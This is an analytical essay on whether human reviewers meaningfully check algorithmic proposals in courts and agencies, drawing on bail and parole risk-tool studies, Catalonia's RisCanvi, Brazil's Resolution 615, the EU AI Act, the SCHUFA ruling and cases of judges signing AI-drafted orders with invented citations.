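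The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges were also consistently lenient towards young defendants, whose risk of reoffending is high.

An outcome measure that counts only new crimes will score this leniency as a mistake. But the judges may have thought that a 19-year-old is less to blame, which is a reason to depart from even an accurate risk score. Some of their other departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than recommended, which may reflect bias by the judges.

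Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to the review, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that people who went to prison would, if released, have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them because of dangers that the score left out, the real increase in reoffending would be larger.

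Judges in Pennsylvania made even less use of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that they "overwhelmingly ignore" its recommendations, and argues that their personal distrust of such tools doesn't explain this.

A high departure rate can therefore be as misleading as a low one. A judge who never reads the recommendation will depart from it whenever it differs from her own view, so she will look like a vigorous reviewer in the statistics. If she decides well on her own, nobody is worse off, but she isn't checking the software any more than someone who accepts every recommendation.

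### Which departures help

Some judges depart from recommendations for better reasons than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could override a bail algorithm. The judges who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances in the case report. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a poor predictor of how someone will behave before trial.

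Both groups used information the software didn't have, but only one group's information mattered. This is another reason for a court to have reviewers record the page they relied on for each decision. The court could then see that one reviewer keeps finding late payment dates, while another keeps rejecting valid claims because the contract form looks old.

Departures can also do harm because people are inconsistent. In a study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A model that imitated the judges' decisions would also have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it copied their general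 habits without their day-to-day variation.

This doesn't contradict the Dane County result, because the algorithms are different. The PSA is a short points system, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more complex model and tested it only in simulations. How often a judge should depart from a tool's advice depends on how good that advice is.

Judges also deferred to other people's proposals long before they had software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when they set bail, yet seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described how three quarters of the participants decided on bail. A court that replaces a clerk's note with a software proposal may not reduce checking much, because its judges may have done little checking before.

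### The 95% in Catalonia

Officials in Catalonia appear to agree with software far more often than American judges do. Their RisCanvi tool predicts reoffending and other harm, such as violence in prison. About 100 officials, called validators, decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, who headed the prison system's rehabilitation service, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the two match "in 95% of cases, if not more".

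This is a statement in an interview rather than a published statistic. It does not distinguish between RisCanvi's five types of risk or between the short version (ten questions) and the full one (43). It also doesn't show how often the validators would have chosen the same level without seeing RisCanvi's result. Most assessments rate the risk as low, so they would often agree with RisCanvi anyway.

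The way staff use RisCanvi raises the figure further. Psychologists, social workers and others interview the prisoner and rate the risk factors, and the software adds up their ratings. A validator who agrees with the result is partly agreeing with her colleagues. Staff who know the tool may also adjust a rating until the level looks right to them, and this would appear in the statistics as agreement.

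The tool's accuracy shows what the 95% could mean in practice. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit, found that RisCanvi failed to give a high rating to 40% to 100% of the people who later did what it was supposed to predict, depending on the type of risk and the version. For general reoffending, the full version missed 81%. The audit attributes these rates to cut-off points that keep false alarms low and to the rarity of some of the outcomes.

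In the audit's data, about 30 of every 100 released prisoners reoffended, roughly 24 of them after a low or medium rating. If officials changed the level in five cases out of 100, they could have raised the rating of at most five of those 24 people.

This means human review could not have been correcting most of what the tool missed. It doesn't prove neglect, because a medium rating is still a warning and the officials may have had no better way to tell who would reoffend.

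In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to build 78 models that were almost equally accurate but weighted the risk factors differently. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for 91% of people. If Camps is right, officials agree with RisCanvi more often than these models agree with each other. That makes it less likely that the officials form their own view from scratch, though the comparison is loose because the models predict only whether someone will reoffend, while RisCanvi has up to three risk levels.

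The tool's influence on officials may even be good. Castillo Ocaranza, one of the two researchers, describes RisCanvi as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If officials would otherwise rate prisoners as more dangerous, but no more accurately, accepting the tool's rating spares some prisoners an unnecessarily harsh one.

All the models in the pool made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most of the others were close to the threshold between the two predictions. A court could run several models on each claim and send its reviewers the claims on which the models disagree, though this would miss any error that the models share.

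A departure also has to affect how the proposal is used afterwards. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole. A court that keeps a rejected proposal in the file, where a party or a later judge can find it, risks the same problem. It should keep the proposal for auditors and mark clearly that the reviewer rejected it.

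### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Staff can also dislike a system and use it anyway. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A job centre employee asked multiple-choice questions, and the software calculated the profile from the answers. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people got the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to get the third profile, which reduced a person's chances of getting help.

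AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The government later decided to scrap it. These figures are job centres' opinions, so they don't measure how often clerks changed a profile. But they show why a low rate of changes would not have meant that clerks trusted the profiles. A busy clerk may accept a profile she considers useless because changing it takes time and gains her nothing.

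Reversals would not have been a good measure either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived people of a right of appeal. Without appeals, no higher authority routinely tells a job centre that it has made a mistake, so few of its decisions would be reversed even if many were wrong.

### The dispute over automation bias

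Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They think this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. They base this on the frequent departures in American courts, the Dane County trial, and Virginia, where judges relied on the scores less over time. They also cite a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

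A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). That is a sizeable difference, equivalent to a detention rate falling from 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

The review incorrectly states that judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that these judges' decisions matched the recommendations 75.5% of the time, compared with 69.9% for judges who did not see them. Correcting the figure doesn't overturn the conclusion, but the error hides the small effect the recommendations had.

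By contrast, Green argues that human oversight often fails to protect people from faulty software, as do Ruschemeier and Hondrich. *El Estado algorítmico* makes a similar argument about Spain. It draws on legal sources, technical assessments and official documents about RisCanvi and VioGén, another Spanish risk assessment system, and concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice.

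Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. The review examines whether judges defer to software, and in American criminal courts they clearly don't do so routinely. The critics ask whether the human reliably stops the software's mistakes. A judge can fail to do this without deferring, for example by rejecting good and bad recommendations equally often.

Neither side has direct evidence on over-reliance in courts. The Dane County trial has an unaided comparison group, which Catalonia lacks, but no one can tell whether a recommendation to release someone was wrong if that person got cash bail.

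Recommendations that have no average effect may still lead judges to correct some decisions and get as many others wrong. In the Los Angeles trial, there was some over-reliance even though accuracy rose.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is right to reject the idea that judges automatically do what a computer tells them, but its evidence doesn't justify the same confidence about every court. The review covers only risk assessment in criminal justice, mostly in the United States, and leaves out software that drafts documents or classifies cases. It is also not a systematic review, as they acknowledge.

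### From bail hearings to debt claims

Findings about bail apply to repetitive claims only if reviewers have similar reasons to depart from the proposal. Several of the reasons that exist in bail cases are missing in a default case.

A bail judge can consider things the score leaves out, such as how the defendant behaves in court. But a research attorney who reviews Alder's claim has the same 55 pages as the software and no impression of Ms Ruiz, who never came to court. A sentencing judge may also reject a score because he cares about something other than risk, while a research attorney has little room for that kind of disagreement about whether four years have passed.

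Risk scores are also much less accurate than good extraction software. Researchers often measure them with the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A review of six bail tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Judges therefore have good reason to doubt these scores, whereas a reviewer of debt claims may see mostly correct proposals. Research on automation bias suggests that a heavy workload also affects how people respond to advice from software.

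So reviewers should agree with proposals on repetitive claims much more often than in Dane County, partly because the proposals will more often be right and partly because reviewers will check less. The fall in judges' use of the scores in Virginia is weak evidence that court staff will also become more sceptical. Those judges may have stopped using the scores because they found them of little use, whereas a reviewer whose tool is usually right may come to rely on it more.

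In one respect, review should work better for repetitive claims than for bail decisions, because a reviewer can look up facts such as when Ms Ruiz last paid. No one at a bail hearing can know whether the defendant will return to court. If the reviewer misses the payment date, the cause is more likely to be too little time, a poorly designed screen or inattention than that the information was unavailable.

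This also makes repetitive claims easier to study than bail decisions. A second person can later work out the right answer to a debt claim from the file, whether the court granted or refused it, but no one can observe what would have happened if a bail decision had gone the other way.

A court could therefore repeat the Dane County design. The software would produce a proposal for every claim but hide a random half of the proposals from the reviewer. Suppose the proposals are 95% accurate and a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Her decisions will match 86% of the hidden proposals. Suppose she also accepts 97% of the visible ones. The table shows one way these rates could arise in 10,000 claims with hidden proposals and 10,000 with visible ones.

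| | Proposal hidden | Proposal shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions where the proposal is right (9,500 claims) | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Correct decisions where the proposal is wrong (500 claims) | 450 | 200 |
| All correct decisions | 9,000 | 9,605 |
| Agreement with the proposal | 86% | 97% |

The software prevents 855 mistakes and causes 250. Accuracy rises by six percentage points even though the reviewer fails to correct 60% of the wrong proposals, and would get only 10% of those claims wrong working alone. A court that looked only at the rise in agreement could not tell whether she was still reading the claims.

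The court would need to establish the right answer in only some of the 20,000 files. It would start with those where the reviewer and the proposal differ, because at least one of them is wrong. It would then check a random sample of the claims where they agree, because some of those will be wrong too.

### Counting edits to drafts

For drafts by language models, acceptance is harder to define, because changing a comma and replacing "grant" with "refuse" both count as edits. If a court reports that judges edited 80% of drafts, the judges may have corrected serious errors or only adjusted the style.

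A useful report would separately count changes to the outcome, the facts or reasons, and the wording. Software can do part of this by comparing the draft with the signed decision and listing every changed date, amount or citation. Suppose judges edited 800 of 1,000 drafts, changing only the wording in 780, a fact in 15 and the outcome in five. If auditors find a factual error in 60 of the same 1,000 drafts, the judges corrected at most a quarter of those errors, despite editing 80% of the drafts.

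The measured rate of departure also depends on whose edits the court counts. The judges whose approvals made Prometea famous received drafts that lawyers had already reviewed. If a clerk corrects a draft before the judge sees it, comparing the version the judge received with the signed decision will not reveal the correction. To count such corrections, the court must save the software's first draft as well as the version that reached the judge.

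## What the law requires of the person who signs

Rules on AI in courts can require presence, competence or proof. Presence means that a person makes the final decision. Competence means that this person has the training, authority and information to disagree with the software. Proof means a record from which someone else can tell that the check took place. An attorney who approves 400 of Alder's default judgments with one click is present and may well be competent, but there is no proof that she opened Ms Ruiz's file. A court that saves the software's first draft can later show what its reviewer changed, but few laws require courts to save it.

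### Brazil's Resolution 615

Brazil has rules specifically for courts. The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) replaced rules from 2020 and gave courts twelve months to adapt their existing tools.

Several articles require a human to be involved. Article 34 requires systems to include human supervision and to let the judge change any output. Under Article 32, users never have to follow a proposal, and the software may not replace their final authority. Article 10 bans tools that rule out human review or make the user depend completely on the proposed outcome. A screen that lets a reviewer approve 400 claims with one click could satisfy all three articles, because the reviewer is free to reject the proposals. Software that accepts a proposal when nobody responds for ten days would violate Article 33, which requires a competent authority to review the case and issue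 the final decision.

Article 3 calls for continuous training in the risks of automation and in judging AI output critically. Article 32 entitles users to examine the data behind a proposal and the system's assumptions and methods. Such access is hard to provide for a tool like Athos because no reviewer can read its vectors.

Articles 19 and 20 add a stricter rule for language models. The judge must guide, interpret, verify and review their output and remains fully responsible for the decision. Read literally, this means a clerk's check is not enough. But the resolution sets no minimum time per file and no limit on how many decisions a judge may sign in a day, so the duty is the same whatever the caseload.

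Brazil has the most demanding rules on proof. When generative AI helps to draft a decision, Article 19 of its resolution requires the court's system to record this automatically. For high-risk tools, Article 13 also requires a record of the "degree of human supervision" behind the results. The resolution doesn't define this phrase, so a court might simply enter "reviewed by judge" in every file. To help an auditor, the entry would have to be more specific, such as the page on which the reviewer found the date of last payment.

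Courts must report an incident to a national AI committee within 72 hours if it harms system operations, data security or the delivery of services. A court could argue that this does not cover a template that counts the time limit from the wrong date, because the system still runs normally even if 20 people wrongly lose their cases. The committee can monitor courts that break the rules and refer them to other authorities, but it cannot discipline them itself.

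### What counts as high risk in Brazil

An annex to the resolution rates the risk of AI tools by their purpose. Grouping cases, extracting information and summarising documents are low-risk if a human supervises. Producing texts that help a judge draft a decision is also low-risk, as long as the judge supervises and completes the document according to his or her own instructions. Calculating damages and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts are high-risk.

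A draft that grants Alder's claim fits two of these descriptions, because it applies the four-year limit to a date and is also a text for the judge to complete. The most sensible way to tell them apart is by who chose the outcome. The software is a drafting aid if the judge decides to grant the claim and then uses the software to write the decision. But if the software determines that Alder should win, it has reached a conclusion about the law and the facts.

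Tools classified as high-risk need regular audits, continuous monitoring and a published impact assessment, and courts may not use private or outside language models for high-risk purposes. A judge in Minas Gerais could therefore use the court's Gemini access to write up a decision, but not to find out who should win. The court that builds or buys a tool makes the initial classification, so it has a reason to call a proposal generator a drafting aid to avoid these requirements, though the national committee can change the classification.

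### When a court tool is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

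The best guide to the boundary is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Comments closed on 23 June, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for a final version. Even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, according to the general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

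Under the draft, a high-risk tool stays high-risk even if a human reviews its output. Its risk class depends on its intended purpose, and the European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change that purpose. In Brazil, by contrast, supervision is one of the conditions for a low-risk rating.

Article 6(3) can exempt a tool whose purpose is on the list if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its own tool qualifies. A tool that profiles people cannot qualify. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects such as reliability or likely behaviour. In the Commission's view, a preparatory tool may supply general information to the person who decides. A tool that recommends an outcome in a specific case plays too large a part in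 the decision to be preparatory.

The table compares the two sets of rules. Some EU entries apply the draft's examples to slightly different tools, and the low ratings in Brazil assume that a human supervises.

| What the software does | Brazil | EU draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Groups claims by recurring facts | Low risk | Probably exempt |
| Lists the events in the evidence by date | Low risk | Not high-risk |
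| Summarises the key arguments | Low risk | Probably high-risk |
| Suggests precedents that fit the facts of the claim | Low risk | Probably high-risk |
| Writes reasons for an outcome the judge has chosen | Low risk | Probably high-risk |
| Proposes the outcome | High risk | High-risk |

### Grouping with and without a proposal

In the draft's example about repetitive claims, a system extracts the relevant facts from each claim, groups the claims by those facts, searches for similar earlier decisions, and suggests an outcome and text for the judgment. The Commission considers the whole system high-risk because its parts together can influence the decision. A system that only extracted facts and grouped claims could qualify as preparatory.

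Besides grouping appeals, OLGA, the Stuttgart court's system, inserts prices and mileages into the templates for rejecting them and can calculate damages. Taken as a whole, it looks more like the high-risk system in the example than the exempt one. The draft also has an example close to Alder's case, a system that drafts payment orders for undisputed debts, and the Commission allows no exemption for it.

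It makes sense to treat a proposal more strictly than a group, but the error in Ms Ruiz's file arises before the proposal. If the software copies the wrong year and a person relies on it to decide, the exempt step has determined the outcome. The Commission partly deals with this by refusing the exemption when a tool's output feeds another system that materially influences the decision. But that doesn't help if a clerk reads the extracted date and grants the claim.

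Classifying tools by their intended purpose also fails to account for how a court uses them. The appeal panel in Minas Gerais used Radar, a search engine, to find hundreds of similar appeals, then decided them together in one act. The draft excludes ordinary search engines from the high-risk class, but if nobody checked the search results, Radar's list determined who received the standard vote.

The exemptions give courts some reason to let people judge first. A tool qualifies if it compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts the draft doesn't address. It loses the exemption if it offers a substantially different solution. A screen that shows the reviewer a proposal only after she has answered would therefore still be high-risk. The court could use it, but both the court and the provider would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

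### What Article 14 adds

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

The awareness requirement is modest, and a provider might try to meet it with training and an on-screen warning, neither of which shows that reviewers catch wrong proposals. Article 26 requires more of the court, which must assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An attorney with four minutes to review 55 pages could plausibly argue that she lacks the necessary support, although the Act doesn't specify how much time is enough.

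The Act requires more evidence about the software than about the reviewer. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, but nobody has to measure how often reviewers catch its errors. The Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system, with some exceptions, but it doesn't require a second reviewer for a proposed judgment.

High-risk systems must also generate logs, which courts have to keep for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. A log can show when a reviewer opened a proposal and when she accepted it. But the log may have been deleted by the time a debtor in Ms Ruiz's position hears of the judgment. A court that wants the log to be useful should keep it for as long as someone can challenge the judgment.

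### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a test based on the decision rather than the software's purpose. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

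A human signature might not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In a case before the EU Court of Justice, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA for access to her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023.

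The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could not have explained how the score was calculated because it didn't know.

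EU data protection authorities had already taken a similar view in 2018 guidelines. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The attorney who approves a whole batch from a summary would probably not meet this test.

### Does Article 22 reach judges?

The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. A party would therefore probably have to raise Article 22 with a court. Only natural persons can rely on Article 22, so a passenger could invoke it against an automated judgment but an airline could not.

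How far the SCHUFA ruling extends to judgments is unsettled. A judgment has legal effects, and a judge who signs nearly every proposal resembles a lender who follows nearly every score. But the argument about the gap in protection is weaker for courts. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, each with part of the explanation, whereas a court that runs its own software has the file, the proposal and the decision. It may also owe the parties reasons. The same gap can arise if a company supplies the software and keeps its workings secret. National law could also authorise automated decisions in some cases if it included suitable safeguards.

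A trial that hides some proposals could help show whether a judge draws strongly on the proposals they see. A high agreement rate isn't enough to settle this. In the last section's invented trial, seeing the proposal changed the decision in at least 11% of claims. No court has said how large such an effect must be to count as drawing strongly on a proposal.

A tool that only groups claims usually makes no decision about anyone. But if a panel approves a whole group in one act and nobody checks whether each claim belongs in it, the grouping determines the outcome, and a party could argue that it was the real decision.

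### Judges who signed unchecked text

Most known cases of judges signing text that nobody had checked involve invented or misquoted sources. These are probably not the most common errors, but they are easy to prove because anyone can look up a precedent and find that it doesn't exist. To notice a wrong payment date, someone has to open the right file.

A California commissioner, a judicial officer who handles some cases in place of a judge, signed an order that cited two invented precedents. The case was about a dog whose former owner, Torres Campos, had asked for shared custody and visits after his partnership ended. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that the other side's lawyer introduced the precedents. Torres Campos's lawyer didn't notice they were invented and repeated them in the proposed order that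 the commissioner signed.

Torres Campos's side found out about the error only after the commissioner had issued the order, according to the law firm AALRR's *A plaintiff, a defendant and a judge walk into an AI trap*. In March 2026 the appeal court left the order in place, although the commissioner had not verified the authorities it cited. The court held that Torres Campos had forfeited the right to challenge the decision because his lawyer had missed the error and submitted the text. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* adds that the court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases and warned that judges must verify authorities before they sign. Bernard Barmann, a supervising judge, concludes in *Don't sign blind* (2026) that judges and lawyers now share this duty.

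*California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* (Volokh, 2026) describes another California case, a dispute over a protective order for a child. Opposing counsel did notice the errors in time and quickly told the trial court, but the judge relied on an invented case anyway.

Two American federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix, whose lawyer pointed out that the order contained invented quotations and misdescribed precedents. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, and the state's lawyers noticed that his order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

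Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. An intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion, against his chambers' policy, and a law clerk had used another AI tool, Perplexity, to help draft Wingate's order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals then put his AI policy in writing. Wingate introduced an independent review by a second clerk and had staff attach printed copies of the cited cases to each draft. Of these measures, the printouts come closest to proving that the cited cases exist, because staff have to find each case to print it.

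### The annulled judgment in Chubut

In Chubut, a province in southern Argentina, judges disagreed about whether a failure to check is enough to annul a judgment. In April 2025, the province adopted rules on generative AI, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which require human control and validation of every result. Two months later, a judge in the town of Esquel sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery.

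The defence appealed over the evidence and the sentence. While examining those complaints, the appeal judges found a leftover line in which a chatbot told the user that section IV was ready to copy and paste without citations. That section rejected the defence's objections to two central pieces of evidence, camera footage and an expert report.

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had recorded neither his use of AI nor his instructions to it, so the appeal judges couldn't tell whether he or the software had done the reasoning. One of them added that removing the citations had left the parties unable to check the sources. The appeal judges also admitted that they would never have discovered the AI use without the leftover line.

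On 13 March 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that the AI rules bind judges but that breaking them doesn't by itself invalidate a judgment. Annulment requires a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party. Other courts may review the reasons a judge gives but not the private deliberation behind them, and judges don't have to document the tools they used. The court sent the case back to the appeal court for different judges to decide the defence's original complaints.

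A good argument supports the highest court's position. Judges have long used clerks, books and earlier drafts without listing them, and a correct judgment doesn't become wrong because software wrote a paragraph. If every breach led to annulment, an unchecked batch of 400 judgments with errors in 20 would be annulled in full, and 380 claimants would lose correct judgments.

But reasoning can be sound and still rely on a wrong date. Ms Ruiz can show concrete harm only if someone compares the date with the statement, and nobody made that comparison.

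In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues for a stricter rule under which fabricated legal authority would lead to automatic reversal, without proof that it affected the outcome. That would work for invented precedents, which are easy to identify. If nobody checked a batch of judgments, a court could take the less drastic step of reviewing every file before anyone enforces them.

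### Appeals when the defendant is absent

The errors in California, New Jersey, Mississippi and Chubut were discovered in cases where both sides took part. Opposing lawyers found several of them, and the Esquel judges were reading the judgment only because the defence had appealed. In a default case, there is no opponent to look for errors, and nobody appeals unless the defendant finds out about the judgment and acts.

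Torres Campos lost his objection because his lawyer raised it too late, and a defendant who never answered hasn't raised any objection. In California, people who didn't actually learn of a debt buyer's lawsuit in time to defend themselves can still ask the court to set the judgment aside. They must do so within six years of the judgment or 180 days of first learning of the lawsuit, whichever comes first. Someone who received the papers and ignored them generally has to rely on narrower grounds and a shorter deadline.

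Even a generous deadline helps only defendants who find the error. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of those who wrongly lost learn of the judgment in time, a fifth of those realise that the claim was too old, half of these file a motion, and every motion succeeds. The court would then correct 5% of its errors. If Los Angeles wrongly grants about 1,200 judgments on such claims a year, as the audit suggests, 60 would be reversed. Improving one step would help little, because most defendants would still drop out at the others. If everyone who spotted the problem filed a motion, for example, the court would still correct only 10% of its errors.

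The court's own audits of accepted proposals can find some of the remaining errors, since they don't depend on the defendant doing anything.

### What parties must be told

Brazil's resolution requires courts to tell the public in plain language that they use AI and that the AI's proposals don't bind the judge. Electronic case systems must also list the models they use. But Article 19 lets the judge decide whether to mention AI in a decision it helped to draft, though the court's system must record the use. A bank customer can therefore find out that the court uses a grouping tool without learning whether it put her claim in the wrong group.

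The EU's AI Act will require courts to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither duty covers a tool that is exempt because it only prepares the decision, so a passenger might never hear about the software that grouped her claim.

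Some consumers have stronger rights outside court. The European Commission notes that 2025 amendments to the EU's rules on out-of-court consumer disputes require the dispute body to tell the parties when it uses automated means in deciding. The parties can then ask for a human to review the outcome. These rights also apply when the body uses simple rule-based software that falls outside the AI Act.

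California law would help Ms Ruiz less. The state's court rule on generative AI, in force since September 2025, requires court policies to provide for disclosure when a work given to the public consists entirely of AI output. That requirement would probably not cover a judgment that a research attorney approved and a judge signed.

The Esquel judges argued for disclosing AI use because a party can't challenge an influence she doesn't know about. They asked whether the chatbot had been given the defendant's earlier convictions and whether this had affected its answer on the evidence. Nobody could tell, because the judge who used it had kept no record of what he had typed. Judges who would rather not disclose AI use can argue that nobody announces which paragraphs a clerk wrote, and that people would soon stop reading a standard notice on every decision.

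The judgment could state the decisive facts and their sources, such as "last payment 9 March 2022, according to the complaint". Ms Ruiz could compare that with her bank records without knowing anything about the software, though the court would still have to send the judgment to an address where she lives. A general notice that the court uses AI would do little to help her, because it wouldn't tell her what to look for.
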